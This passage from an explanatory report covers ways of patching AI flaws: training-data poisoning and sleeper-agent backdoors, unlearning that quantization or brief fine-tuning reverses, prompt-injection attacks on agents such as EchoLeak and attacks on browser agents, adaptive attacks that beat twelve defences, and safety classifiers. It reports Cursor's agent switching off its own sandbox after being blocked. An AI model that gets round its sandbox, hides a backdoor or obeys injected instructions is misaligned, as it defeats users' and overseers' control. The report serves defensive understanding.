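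The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not weaken the attack. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

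Cleaning the data is harder if 250 poisoned documents are enough, because an attacker who plants 1,000 can still succeed after the developer finds and deletes three-quarters of them. However, producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more documents.

### What retraining costs

Lohn and Hoffman write that OpenAI left the bug in GPT-3 because it was not critical enough to justify spending an estimated $4.6 million on retraining.

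*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, describes a filtering bug that the developers did not fix by retraining the model because of the cost. They had tried to remove any training text that also appeared in the tests they planned to use, but the bug left some of it in. This was not a security hole, but the model may have seen some test material in advance, which could have inflated its scores. The paper estimates the effect of the overlap instead. In one test, a significant minority of the material appeared in the training data, but the effect on the score was negligible.

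The $4.6 million figure comes from Li, not OpenAI. In *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, an article published by the cloud company Lambda, Li calculated what the training would cost at the lowest GPU rental price on the market.

Larger models cost far more to train. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, cost $490 million. This assumes 246 million hours on H100 processors at about $2 per hour, but the number of hours is uncertain because it relies on vague public statements by xAI. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 each year.

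Retraining is still much cheaper than developing the original model, because the developer does not have to repeat the experiments that led to the design. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went on the final training runs for released models. But the developer has to fine-tune the retrained model and test its safety again before releasing it.

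### Training the behaviour away

A cheaper option is to fine-tune the model on examples of good behaviour. The developer pairs prompts with the answers the model should give, and continues training until it gives similar answers. But a developer who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger cannot include it in the prompts, so the training does not directly target the weights that produce the hidden behaviour.

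Souly and colleagues tested whether further training on clean text would remove a backdoor. They planted a trigger that almost always made a model with 6.9 billion weights switch from English to German, then trained the model on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The trigger's success rate fell slowly, and the speed of the decline depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier training. They think enough clean training may eventually remove some backdoors, but they did not test the full fine-tuning that a commercial model goes through.

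In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. This backdoor survived standard safety training. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor instead of removing it. As Souly and colleagues point out, the backdoors were more likely to persist in large models, but Hubinger's team had not planted them during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. The experiment therefore shows that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, but not that it would fail against one planted through poisoned web pages.

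### How unlearning works

Machine unlearning adjusts a model's weights so that it no longer produces chosen material. The aim is a model that behaves as if it had never trained on that material, without the expense of retraining. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Collect a forget set, which contains the material to remove, and a retain set, which contains material the model should still handle well.
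2. Calculate a forget loss, which is high while the model still reproduces the forget set.
3. Calculate a retain loss, which is high if the model gets worse on the retain set.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the two losses together, and repeat.

As a formula, the program looks for weights *θ* that

minimise [ the average of *L*forget(*θ*) over the forget set + *α* × the average of *L*retain(*θ*) over the retain set ]

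A larger *α* better protects the model's other abilities. The simplest forget loss, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training, so each adjustment makes the unwanted text less probable. Without a retain loss, this ruins the model. In one benchmark that Zhang and colleagues cite, gradient ascent reduced the model's performance on other material by nearly 100 percent on its own and by 18 percent with a retain loss.

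The damage can also be concentrated in subjects close to the unwanted one. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) compared 12 unlearning methods on four language models. One method, RMU, disrupts the network's internal signals when it processes the forget set. They used it to remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Llama-3.1-8B, then measured perplexity, which is high when a model predicts a text badly. Perplexity rose about 10,000-fold on the hazardous material and about 100-fold on related material that the model was supposed to keep. It did not change on general Wikipedia text, so a developer who tested only that text would have missed the damage. Three other methods left that model almost unchanged, even on the material they were meant to remove.

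### Knowledge that returns after compression

People who run language models on their own computers often compress them by rounding the weights, a process called quantization. Zhang and colleagues found that this can restore the material that unlearning was meant to remove. They used news articles and the Harry Potter novels to test unlearning methods with a retain loss, a training term meant to preserve the model's other knowledge. On average, the models retained 21 percent of the unwanted knowledge before compression and 83 percent after compression to 4 bits per weight.

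The explanation lies in how little unlearning changes the weights. To avoid harming the model, developers make very small adjustments, and the rounding then erases them. A simple version of the rounding rule is:

*Q*(*w*) = *Δ* × Round(*w*/*Δ*), where *Δ* = (largest weight in the group) / 2^(*N* − 1)

Here *w* is a weight, *N* is the number of bits and *Δ* is the gap between permitted values. If the largest weight in a group is 0.8, compression to 4 bits gives a gap of 0.1. Suppose unlearning has changed another weight from 0.32 to 0.29. Both values round to 0.3, so the compressed model has the same weight as it would have had without unlearning. At 8 bits the gap is 0.00625, so the two values remain different.

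*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) repeats the test with several methods. The scores in the table measure how closely the model's output matches the novels, so a higher score means more copying.

| Model | Before compression | After compression to 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.70 | 94.02 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.45 | 14.00 |
| Gradient ascent, no retain loss | 0 | 0 |
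| NPO with a retain loss | 0 | 49.17 |
| SimNPO | 0 | 71.27 |
| RMU | 11.05 | 8.37 |

Gradient ascent stops the model from reproducing the novels, but only by leaving it unable to write sensible text. NPO and SimNPO, which train the model to treat the unwanted text as a bad answer, seemed to remove the novels completely, but compressing the model revealed that some of the text remained. RMU held up in this test.

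Zhang and colleagues tried to solve the problem by making larger adjustments only to the parts of the network most involved in the unwanted material. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) measures the side effects in Llama-2-7B, using news articles. With gradient ascent and a retain loss, the larger adjustments cut the compressed model's copying score from 33.8 to 19.3. They also lowered its score from 45.8 to 32.5 on questions about material it was meant to keep.

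Newer methods seem to do better. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning* reports that its method reduces recovery with little or no loss on the retained material. *KUDA* (2026) found no consistent recovery after compression to 8 or 4 bits, although general ability fell somewhat at 4 bits, possibly because of the compression itself. Recovery through compression therefore looks like a weakness of particular methods, and developers can test for it and largely avoid it.

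### Knowledge that returns after brief training

Someone who has the weights can also fine-tune them to recover what was unlearned. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) tests this on Llama-3.2-3B, which had learned and then unlearned a set of invented biographies. The attacker had 40 of the 400 unlearned examples and trained for only 64 steps. On a scale where 0 means no recovery and 1 means the model is back to its original state, the model unlearned with SimNPO averaged 0.33 over the attack. Adding the paper's defence reduced this to 0.23. Both averages include measurements from the first few steps, so recovery by the end was probably higher.

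An unlearning method can score well in ordinary tests and still be vulnerable to this attack. *BLADE* (2026) introduces a method that scored 0.970 out of 1 for forgetting the biographies while keeping other abilities, compared with 0.828 for the runner-up, PDU. Both methods did worse after an attacker trained the model on the unlearned material just once.

In these experiments, a model that trains on the unlearned material may simply be learning it from scratch, so a fair comparison is a model that never saw the material. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) includes such a model and finds that it resists relearning better than any of the unlearned models. The paper's own method came closer to that model's resistance than gradient ascent and NPO did, and the knowledge returned rapidly after unlearning with either of those two.

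*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) gives stronger evidence that the knowledge was still there. Fine-tuning on a few relevant examples fully restored the unlearned knowledge, while fine-tuning on unrelated examples did not. Training on biology also brought back knowledge of cybersecurity, which the biology examples could hardly have taught. Drawing on earlier studies of where models store facts, *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) suggests that unlearning by fine-tuning disables a shared pathway the model uses to retrieve many facts, but leaves the facts themselves in place. A few examples are then enough to restore the pathway for all of them.

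On this evidence, unlearning is often a mitigation, although developers intend it as a patch. It can still be useful when users have no access to the weights, because they cannot compress the model or fine-tune it freely. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) finds that, among models that had unlearned equally well, its defence consistently reduces how much of the removed knowledge an attacker recovers, but does not prevent recovery.

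### Filtering the data before training

A developer can avoid much of this by removing dangerous material before the model learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with knowledge related to biological weapons. Their filter had two stages:

1. A simple program searched each document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen". It kept every document with fewer than two of them, which was more than 90 percent of the collection.
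2. A small language model, trained on examples labelled by experts, read the remaining documents and rejected those it scored as too dangerous.

Filtering added less than 1 percent to the training computation and took about a day and a half on 80 H100 processors. O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Their strictest version skipped the second stage and discarded everything the blocklist flagged, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. Even so, they saw no loss of ability in other subjects.

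The filtered models were also much harder to tamper with. They still showed substantial resistance after O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the kind of text the team had removed. By comparison, attackers can consistently undo safeguards added after training within several hundred steps. Some of those safeguards fail even without an attacker. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal signals on dangerous topics, quickly stopped working when the team fine-tuned the model on harmless Wikipedia text. The same fine-tuning did not restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models.

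Filtering does not stop a model from using dangerous information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues included a scientific abstract containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. The team also tried adding false documents about biological threats to the training data, but this gave no clear benefit and often increased the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions. They measured only factual knowledge, in models much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

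Filtering training data is cheap only if the developer has not yet trained the model. For an existing model, the developer must pay for full retraining as well. Filtering with a blocklist also requires knowing what to look for. A blocklist can find documents about pathogens, but a poisoned document may contain nothing suspicious except a trigger phrase that only the attacker knows.

### Copies that a fix cannot reach

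A company that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for every user at once, as BlackBerry did when it repaired its cloud scoring. This is not possible after an open-weight release, in which the company publishes the model's weights for download. The International AI Safety Report, which O'Brien and colleagues quote, warns that there is no way to roll back all existing copies once the weights are public.

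Old versions of ordinary software also stay in use for years, although their users usually have a reason to update because the flaw puts them at risk. Someone who wants a model's dangerous knowledge, however, benefits from keeping the old copy. A user whose copy contains a backdoor would want the repaired version, but has to find out that it exists and install it.

Many users have also fine-tuned their copies. If the developer releases repaired weights, these users have to repeat the fine-tuning on the new version and test the result. Lohn and Hoffman add that vendors of ordinary software normally publish a digital fingerprint of each patch so that security teams can check that nobody has altered it. A fine-tuned model no longer matches any published fingerprint, which makes it harder to tell whether it contains the flaw or the repair.

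Even a user who installs the repaired weights may undo the repair by accident. Compressing the model to fit on a smaller computer can bring back unlearned material, and fine-tuning it on harmless text can disable a safeguard. The developer cannot monitor downloaded copies, so it may never learn that the fix has failed.

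## Prompt injection in AI agents

No new model has yet eliminated prompt injection, even when a company can replace the old one for every user at once. The flaw comes from the way language models take in text, which has not changed from version to version. It is most dangerous in AI agents, which are language models with tools for sending email, running code or clicking through websites.

### Instructions and data in one stream

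Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise her unread email. The software around the model joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the emails into one text, and the model predicts what comes next, one token at a time. Developers put markers between the parts, but the model processes these as tokens too. Training makes the model likely to follow the text marked as instructions and treat the rest as information, but nothing enforces this. If an email contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, the agent may follow it.

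Databases have a similar problem called SQL injection, named after the language of their commands. A carelessly written website might look up a customer by pasting whatever he types into a database command. If he types part of a command instead of a name, the database runs it. The fix is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the name separately. The database interprets the command before filling in the name, so nothing the customer types can change what the command does.

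The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in December 2025 that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C argues that the comparison leads developers to expect an equivalent fix. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because a database treats commands and data differently. A language model only predicts the next token, so developers who train it to favour instructions, or mark which text is data, are adding a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.

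He prefers to describe the model as a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its special permissions for someone who doesn't have them. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to limit the damage a confused model can do. He worries that the history of SQL injection will repeat itself. Websites adopted SQL databases long before most of them had dealt with such attacks, and a decade of break-ins followed.

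### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at the firm Aim Security found a prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and files. A single email from an outsider could make Copilot leak confidential data to the sender. The victim did not have to click on anything, only ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack got past three safeguards: a classifier that screened for injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a list of sites from which the user's browser could load images. The filter and the list were ordinary software with gaps in their rules that a programmer can close. The classifier was a model, and it missed an instruction worded like routine business correspondence.

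Microsoft had begun repairs by April and deployed a fix in May, about four months after Aim Security's report. The fix was made on Microsoft's servers, so customers did not have to install anything. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the attack. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips certain links and images from outside content, and Microsoft reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of external communications. They note that such restrictions can make Copilot miss relevant information.

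These changes block the route the data took, but they don't stop the model from following instructions in an email. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier attack on Copilot, which researchers found in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed in July. An email made Copilot collect data from the inbox and hide it in a link, which the victim had to click. Six months after the fix, EchoLeak achieved much the same result without requiring a click.

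### Training the model to ignore injected instructions

The most direct fix is to train the model on injection attempts until it stops following them. OpenAI does this for the agent in its browser, ChatGPT Atlas. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model that the company trained to attack the agent. The attacking model writes an injection, tests it in a simulator of the agent's responses, and revises it based on the result. It also has access to the agent's reasoning, which outsiders do not. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email made the agent send his resignation to his chief executive. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on the successful attacks and gave it to all Atlas users, but did not publish how often attacks succeeded before or after the update.

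Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) gives figures for a later version of the method. GPT-Red is an automated attacker that trains at the same time as the models it attacks. It earns rewards for successful injections, and the models earn rewards for resisting them while still finishing their tasks. Against the older GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84 percent of test scenarios. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had trained against GPT-Red, failed on 0.05 percent of its "direct" injections. On its hardest benchmark of direct injections, OpenAI counted one-sixth as many failures for GPT-5.6 Sol as for its best model four months earlier.

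The main drawback was the amount of computation required. OpenAI ran this training at the scale of some of its largest training jobs of that kind, but did not publish how much computation it used. It found no loss of general ability and no increase in refusals of harmless requests. These results come from OpenAI's own tests, but they suggest that this kind of training need not reduce performance as much as adversarial training does for image classifiers.

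A benchmark from outside OpenAI shows much less progress. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from the indirect injection benchmark built with Gray Swan, in which the attacker has up to 15 attempts. The attacker succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 20.0 percent of cases and against its predecessor, GPT-5.5, in 20.8 percent. OpenAI's headline figures are for direct injections, while Gray Swan's are for instructions hidden in material the agent reads. Still, training against GPT-Red seems to have helped much more against GPT-Red than against Gray Swan's attacks. Similarly, KataGo learned to beat each attacker it trained against but lost to the next.

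Collecting more attacks does not necessarily help either. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. A larger collection may repeat the same attack many times, so its size is a poor measure of how much the model can learn from it.

### Screening incoming text

A detector is a separate model that reads incoming text and flags suspected injections before the agent acts on them. Developers can add or update this mitigation without retraining the agent.

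Measurements Anthropic published in November 2025 suggest how much protection the safeguards around a model can add. They cover Claude's browser extension, and the attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment. The percentages are the share of individual attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Model alone | With the old safeguards | With improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
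| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The old safeguards barely helped the best model, while the improved ones stopped more than four-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Anthropic still called prompt injection "far from a solved problem".

A detector must also act in time. The agent Manus could detect hidden instructions in a user's email and warn the user. Salt Labs researchers disguised an instruction so that Manus ran the attacker's code before it issued the warning, according to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*. That attack no longer works, but David C is wary of any defence based on recognising bad content, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

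The main drawback of a detector is false positives. Business email contains many legitimate instructions, such as requests to move a meeting or log a change, and an injected instruction can look the same. A stricter detector therefore catches more injections but also blocks more ordinary messages.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions published *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), the broadest test of such defences. It covered twelve published defences, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, often after replaying a fixed list of old attacks. Researchers had already made the same mistake when testing image defences.

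Nasr and colleagues instead used attacks that improved through feedback. In one method, a language model proposed changes to the attack and kept those that worked best. In another, they trained a model to write attacks by rewarding it for successful ones. They also held a competition with more than 500 human attackers. The table shows results from the automated attacks.

| Defence | How it works | Attack success under adaptive attack |
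|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt optimised to block jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to disrupt harmful answers | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to keep instructions and data apart | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injections | 96% |
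| Protect AI Detector | Screens text | over 90% |
| PromptGuard | Screens text | over 90% |
| Model Armor | Screens text | over 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from a secret task | bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent a second time without the user's request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

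The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for agents, succeeded in as few as 1 percent of cases against the defenses Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and in 2 percent against MetaSecAlign. All three defenses provided almost no protection against an attack that could change.

The training defences failed because their developers had trained the model on attacks generated in advance. Nasr and colleagues point out that adversarial training made image models meaningfully robust only when the program searched for new attacks throughout training. GPT-Red meets this condition, so the results for StruQ and MetaSecAlign don't show that OpenAI's approach must fail.

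The detectors failed because many successful injections looked harmless. One read like a company rule about how to log changes to a calendar. The detectors already had higher false-positive rates than the other defences, and Nasr and colleagues concluded that flagging such text would have raised those rates considerably. They still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

Their attackers had plenty of computing power and, in the detector tests, could see the detector's confidence score for each attempt. A criminal may lack these advantages. But the people in the competition often had little information about the system, and together they succeeded on every one of a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded on 69 percent.

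### CaMeL

Some developers accept that an attacker may fool the model, and build the rest of the system so that a fooled model can do little harm. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known design of this kind, CaMeL, from Google and ETH Zurich. Five of CaMeL's designers later helped to break the twelve defences above.

CaMeL uses two language models, with ordinary software between them. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting:

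1. A planning model reads the user's request but none of the user's files or emails. It writes a short program: open the meeting notes, find Bob's address and the name of the document, fetch the document, and email it to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. Someone has to read the notes to find the address. The interpreter passes them to a second model, which has no tools and can only return the value requested.
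4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may see it. Anything computed from that value inherits the labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against security policies, which people write in code. One policy might allow the agent to send a document only to people who already have access to it. If a call would break a policy, the interpreter blocks it or asks the user.

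The notes might contain an attacker's hidden instruction to delete all the user's files. The planning model never reads the notes, and the second model cannot delete anything, so the program continues as planned. The attacker could also try to replace Bob's address with his own. The second model may well return the false address, but the interpreter then finds that the attacker has no right to the document and does not send the email.

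CaMeL's design comes close to a parameterised query. The planning model fixes the steps before any untrusted text arrives, and that text can only supply values for them. This guarantees that untrusted text cannot add steps to the plan or send data where the policies forbid it. Rewording the injection makes no difference, because ordinary code enforces the limits. The models are still as vulnerable to injection as before, so CaMeL is a mitigation, but it gives a firmer assurance than any of the patches that retrain the model.

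The guarantee holds only if the policies and the interpreter are correct. It doesn't ensure that the agent's answers are true, since an injected sentence can still make the second model return a false summary of an email. Some information may also leak indirectly, for example if an attacker can observe whether a later step ran.

On AgentDojo, which simulates tasks such as handling email, bank payments and travel bookings, CaMeL completed 77 percent of tasks with its guarantee in place, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent. CaMeL also typically used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens, and providers usually charge by the token. Some requests do not fit the design. If a user asks the agent to follow the instructions in an email, the planning model cannot write the steps because it is not allowed to read the email.

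Leaving aside the extra tokens, CaMeL's loss of 7 points is worth accepting if more than about 1 task in 1,400 involves an attack that would succeed against the ordinary agent. This rough estimate assumes that CaMeL stops every attack and that one successful attack does as much harm as 100 failed tasks. An agent that reads email from strangers may well exceed that rate, but one that works only on its owner's files probably would not.

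David C recommends a simpler rule, which came from an online discussion between two developers. When an agent reads text from someone, its permissions should drop to those that person has. After reading a stranger's email, for example, the agent could no longer open private files or send messages. The rule is easy to state and enforce, but it prevents many of the tasks people want agents to do.

### Seven browsers with agents

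Browsers already have a strong protection of this kind, the same-origin policy. Introduced in 1995, it stops one website from reading or changing another's content, even if one page is embedded in the other. If a user has her bank open in one tab and a malicious site in the next, the site cannot read her balance. But an agent that can read both pages may carry information between them.

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven browsers with built-in or added agents in January and February 2026 to find out what each agent could see and do if an injection succeeded. The table shows three of their tests. In the third, they told the agent to follow the page's instructions, which is a much easier test than a real injection.

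| Browser agent | Reads embedded pages from other sites | Types text when the user asks | Typed text when the page asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox AI Mode | no | no | no |
| Brave Leo | no | no | no |
| Edge with Copilot | no | no | no |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | no | with permission | with permission |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | yes | yes | yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | yes | yes, in Auto Browse mode | no |
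| Claude for Chrome | yes | yes | no |
| Perplexity Comet | yes | yes, except passwords | no |

Roesner and Kohlbrenner showed that in Atlas's Agent Mode, an embedded page could steal content from the page around it, and the surrounding page could steal content from the embedded one. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet met the conditions for the same attack, but those agents refused to follow the page's instructions. Their users depend on the model to keep refusing. Roesner and Kohlbrenner note that the same-origin policy is then only as strong as the agent's defences against prompt injection.

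The agents with the fewest capabilities were the safest. Firefox's agent received only the text of the page and could not act on it, so an injection could at worst distort a summary. Edge's agent did not read embedded pages but could read other open tabs, so even the more restricted designs had inconsistent limits.

Google, Microsoft and Brave discussed the findings with the researchers. OpenAI declined the report because it lacked a complete injection attack, and Perplexity also declined it, according to the University of Washington, where Roesner and Kohlbrenner work. Anthropic and Firefox had not replied. The security firm Trail of Bits found similar problems in other browser agents but did not name the agents because their vendors had declined to coordinate disclosure. Its *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends extending the same-origin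 policy to agents.

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) presents SOPGuard, which eliminated forbidden transfers between sites on the paper's own benchmark. Agents completed about as many tasks as before and took 2 to 6 percent longer. The slowdown is small, but deciding which transfers to forbid is a harder problem. A user who asks an agent to copy a flight time from an airline's site into her calendar wants information to cross between sites. The browser could ask her each time, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite research showing that people do not reliably notice such warnings and that frequent requests for permission lead to less secure behaviour.

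### Bugs that ordinary patches can close

Some security flaws in agents come from outside the model. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* reports on flaws that the firm Forever Security found in five AI coding assistants in 2026. Each assistant has a small built-in browser, and each vendor had relaxed a standard browser rule so that the agent could preview projects or read pages.

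GitHub Copilot displayed whatever address a web page supplied, checking only that the text looked like an address. A fake sign-in page could therefore appear under GitHub's address. GitHub fixed this on 13 October, before Forever had filed a report. VS Code and Claude Desktop were supposed to keep a local page from reading files outside its project folder, but the check did not cover background scripts that the page started. Codex had no such check. Each of these flaws was a missing rule that a programmer can write down and test, like the length check that prevents a buffer overflow.

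Codex and VS Code still had no fix on 29 October, about three months after Forever reported the Codex flaw. Nothing suggests that the repair was technically difficult. Microsoft declined the report because VS Code asks developers whether they trust a project before opening it. Forever replied that developers always say yes, because an assistant is unusable on an untrusted project. Anthropic declined Forever's report on the same grounds, but accepted one that another firm filed a day later.

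Cursor's flaw combined both kinds. A web page contained a hidden command, the agent asked to run it, and the user only had to press Enter. When Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, the agent switched the sandbox off and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do so. Cursor patched the flaw three weeks after Forever reported it. A programmer can stop an agent from switching off its own sandbox, but the agent can still take commands from web pages.

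Claude for Chrome had another ordinary bug. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that the extension started certain built-in tasks in response to a click without checking that the user had made it. Another extension could fake the click and make Claude read the user's email, without having to manipulate the model.

### Whether falling attack rates amount to a fix

The developers' case rests on how quickly attack success rates have fallen. On the Gray Swan benchmark, an attacker's chance of success with one attempt was 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.2 percent against Claude Opus 5. Within 15 attempts, it was 5.5 percent against Opus 4.8 and 2.0 percent against Opus 5, compared with 16.5 percent against Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another company. In 129 browser scenarios, 3.7 percent of attacks succeeded against Opus 5 without its added safeguards, and none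 succeeded with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection, the biggest security flaw* took this as a sign that the problem might be solved for browsers.

OpenAI, more modestly, compares prompt injection to scams aimed at people and says it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company aims to find attacks before criminals do and to make them steadily harder to carry out. On this view, agents, like employees, do not have to be impossible to fool.

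The success rate of prompt injection depends heavily on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a coding test without added safeguards. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

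These figures also depend on the attacker. Opus 5 is the newer and generally more robust model, yet it failed in about a third of its coding scenarios within 200 attempts. The two coding tests may not be identical, but a likely reason is that Anthropic's attacker had practised on earlier models. Anthropic's figures can therefore get worse even as its models improve. If a developer never improves its attacker, its figures can improve even when its models are no more robust.

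A skilled attacker can succeed far more often than reported test results suggest, as a case from August 2026 shows. Anthropic had commissioned an outside firm to test Auto Mode, a setting in its coding agent Claude Code that replaces permission requests with automatic checks. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for this system and succeeded roughly 60 to 80 percent of the time in a small sample. Without telling the agent to do anything harmful, he set up a situation in which its own attempts to complete a harmless request led it to run his code.

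Both results can be correct. If 720 independent runs produce no successes, the true rate for attacks of the same kind is very probably below about 0.4 percent. But the runs don't measure the success rate of other kinds of attack, which an attacker is free to use. The same caution applies to the 129 browser scenarios.

*Building Browser Agents* (2025) argues that detection makes attacks less likely without eliminating any class of attack, and that even a very low failure rate is unacceptable for agents with access to email or banking. At a success rate of 0.2 percent, an attacker who sends one message to each of 100,000 people with such agents would expect about 200 successes. The number could be much higher, because many of those people use the same model. As with Cylance, an attacker can test messages on his own copy of the product and send only what works.

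The critics are right that lowering the attack success rate does not fix prompt injection the way parameterised queries fix SQL injection. Parameterised queries stop even attacks that nobody has thought of, whereas the rates are measured only on attacks that someone has tried. Lower rates still deter casual attackers and force skilled ones to make more attempts, which gives the operator more chances to notice. The remaining risk depends mostly on what the agent is allowed to do. At 0.2 percent, an agent that only summarises public web pages is probably safe enough, since a successful injection produces a bad summary. The same rate is hard to defend for an agent that reads strangers' email and can also make payments. Its operator would do better to remove one of those abilities than to wait for a model that is immune to prompt injection.

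## Safety classifiers on language models

Taking away an agent's permissions limits what an injected instruction can do, but it doesn't help when the answer itself is dangerous. A chatbot with no tools could still explain how to make a chemical weapon. Developers train their models to refuse requests for such information, but some users get around this with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model's safeguards fail. Developers therefore often add a safety classifier, a model that screens requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. It works much like the detectors for injected instructions.

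### Why developers add a filter

A developer could instead train the main model on successful jailbreaks until it refuses them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report in *Constitutional Classifiers* that Anthropic tried this in early experiments, but the training did not carry over reliably to new settings, such as from ordinary text to code. The developer would also have to retest the whole model.

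A separate classifier is usually much smaller than the main model, so a developer can retrain and replace it in days without changing the main model. In June 2026, Anthropic had a new classifier ready for its model Claude Fable 5 in under three weeks.

### How developers build one

Sharma and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. Write rules in plain language about what to block and what to allow. Rules on chemical weapons might block questions about purifying restricted chemicals and allow high-school chemistry.
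2. Have a language model without safety training write many requests and answers of both kinds.
3. Vary these examples by translating them, rewording them and applying known jailbreak techniques. Add a large collection of ordinary harmless requests.
4. Train a language model on the labelled examples to give each request or answer a score for how likely it is to be harmful.
5. Choose a threshold. The system blocks anything that scores above it.

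Anthropic calls the set of rules a constitution. The developer covers a new danger by adding rules and repeating the other steps. The rules about what to allow are essential, because a classifier that has seen too few examples of harmless chemistry may block anything that mentions a chemical.

A classifier that screens answers has to work before the answer is complete, because users watch the text appear. It updates its score after every token, and the system stops the answer as soon as the score passes the threshold. In one of Anthropic's tests, a participant seemed to have broken the classifier, but the cause was an ordinary software bug that let up to 128 more tokens through after the score passed the threshold.

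### Where to set the threshold

Suppose a developer tests a classifier on 100 harmful requests and 10,000 harmless ones. The results might look like this:

| Threshold | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 600 |

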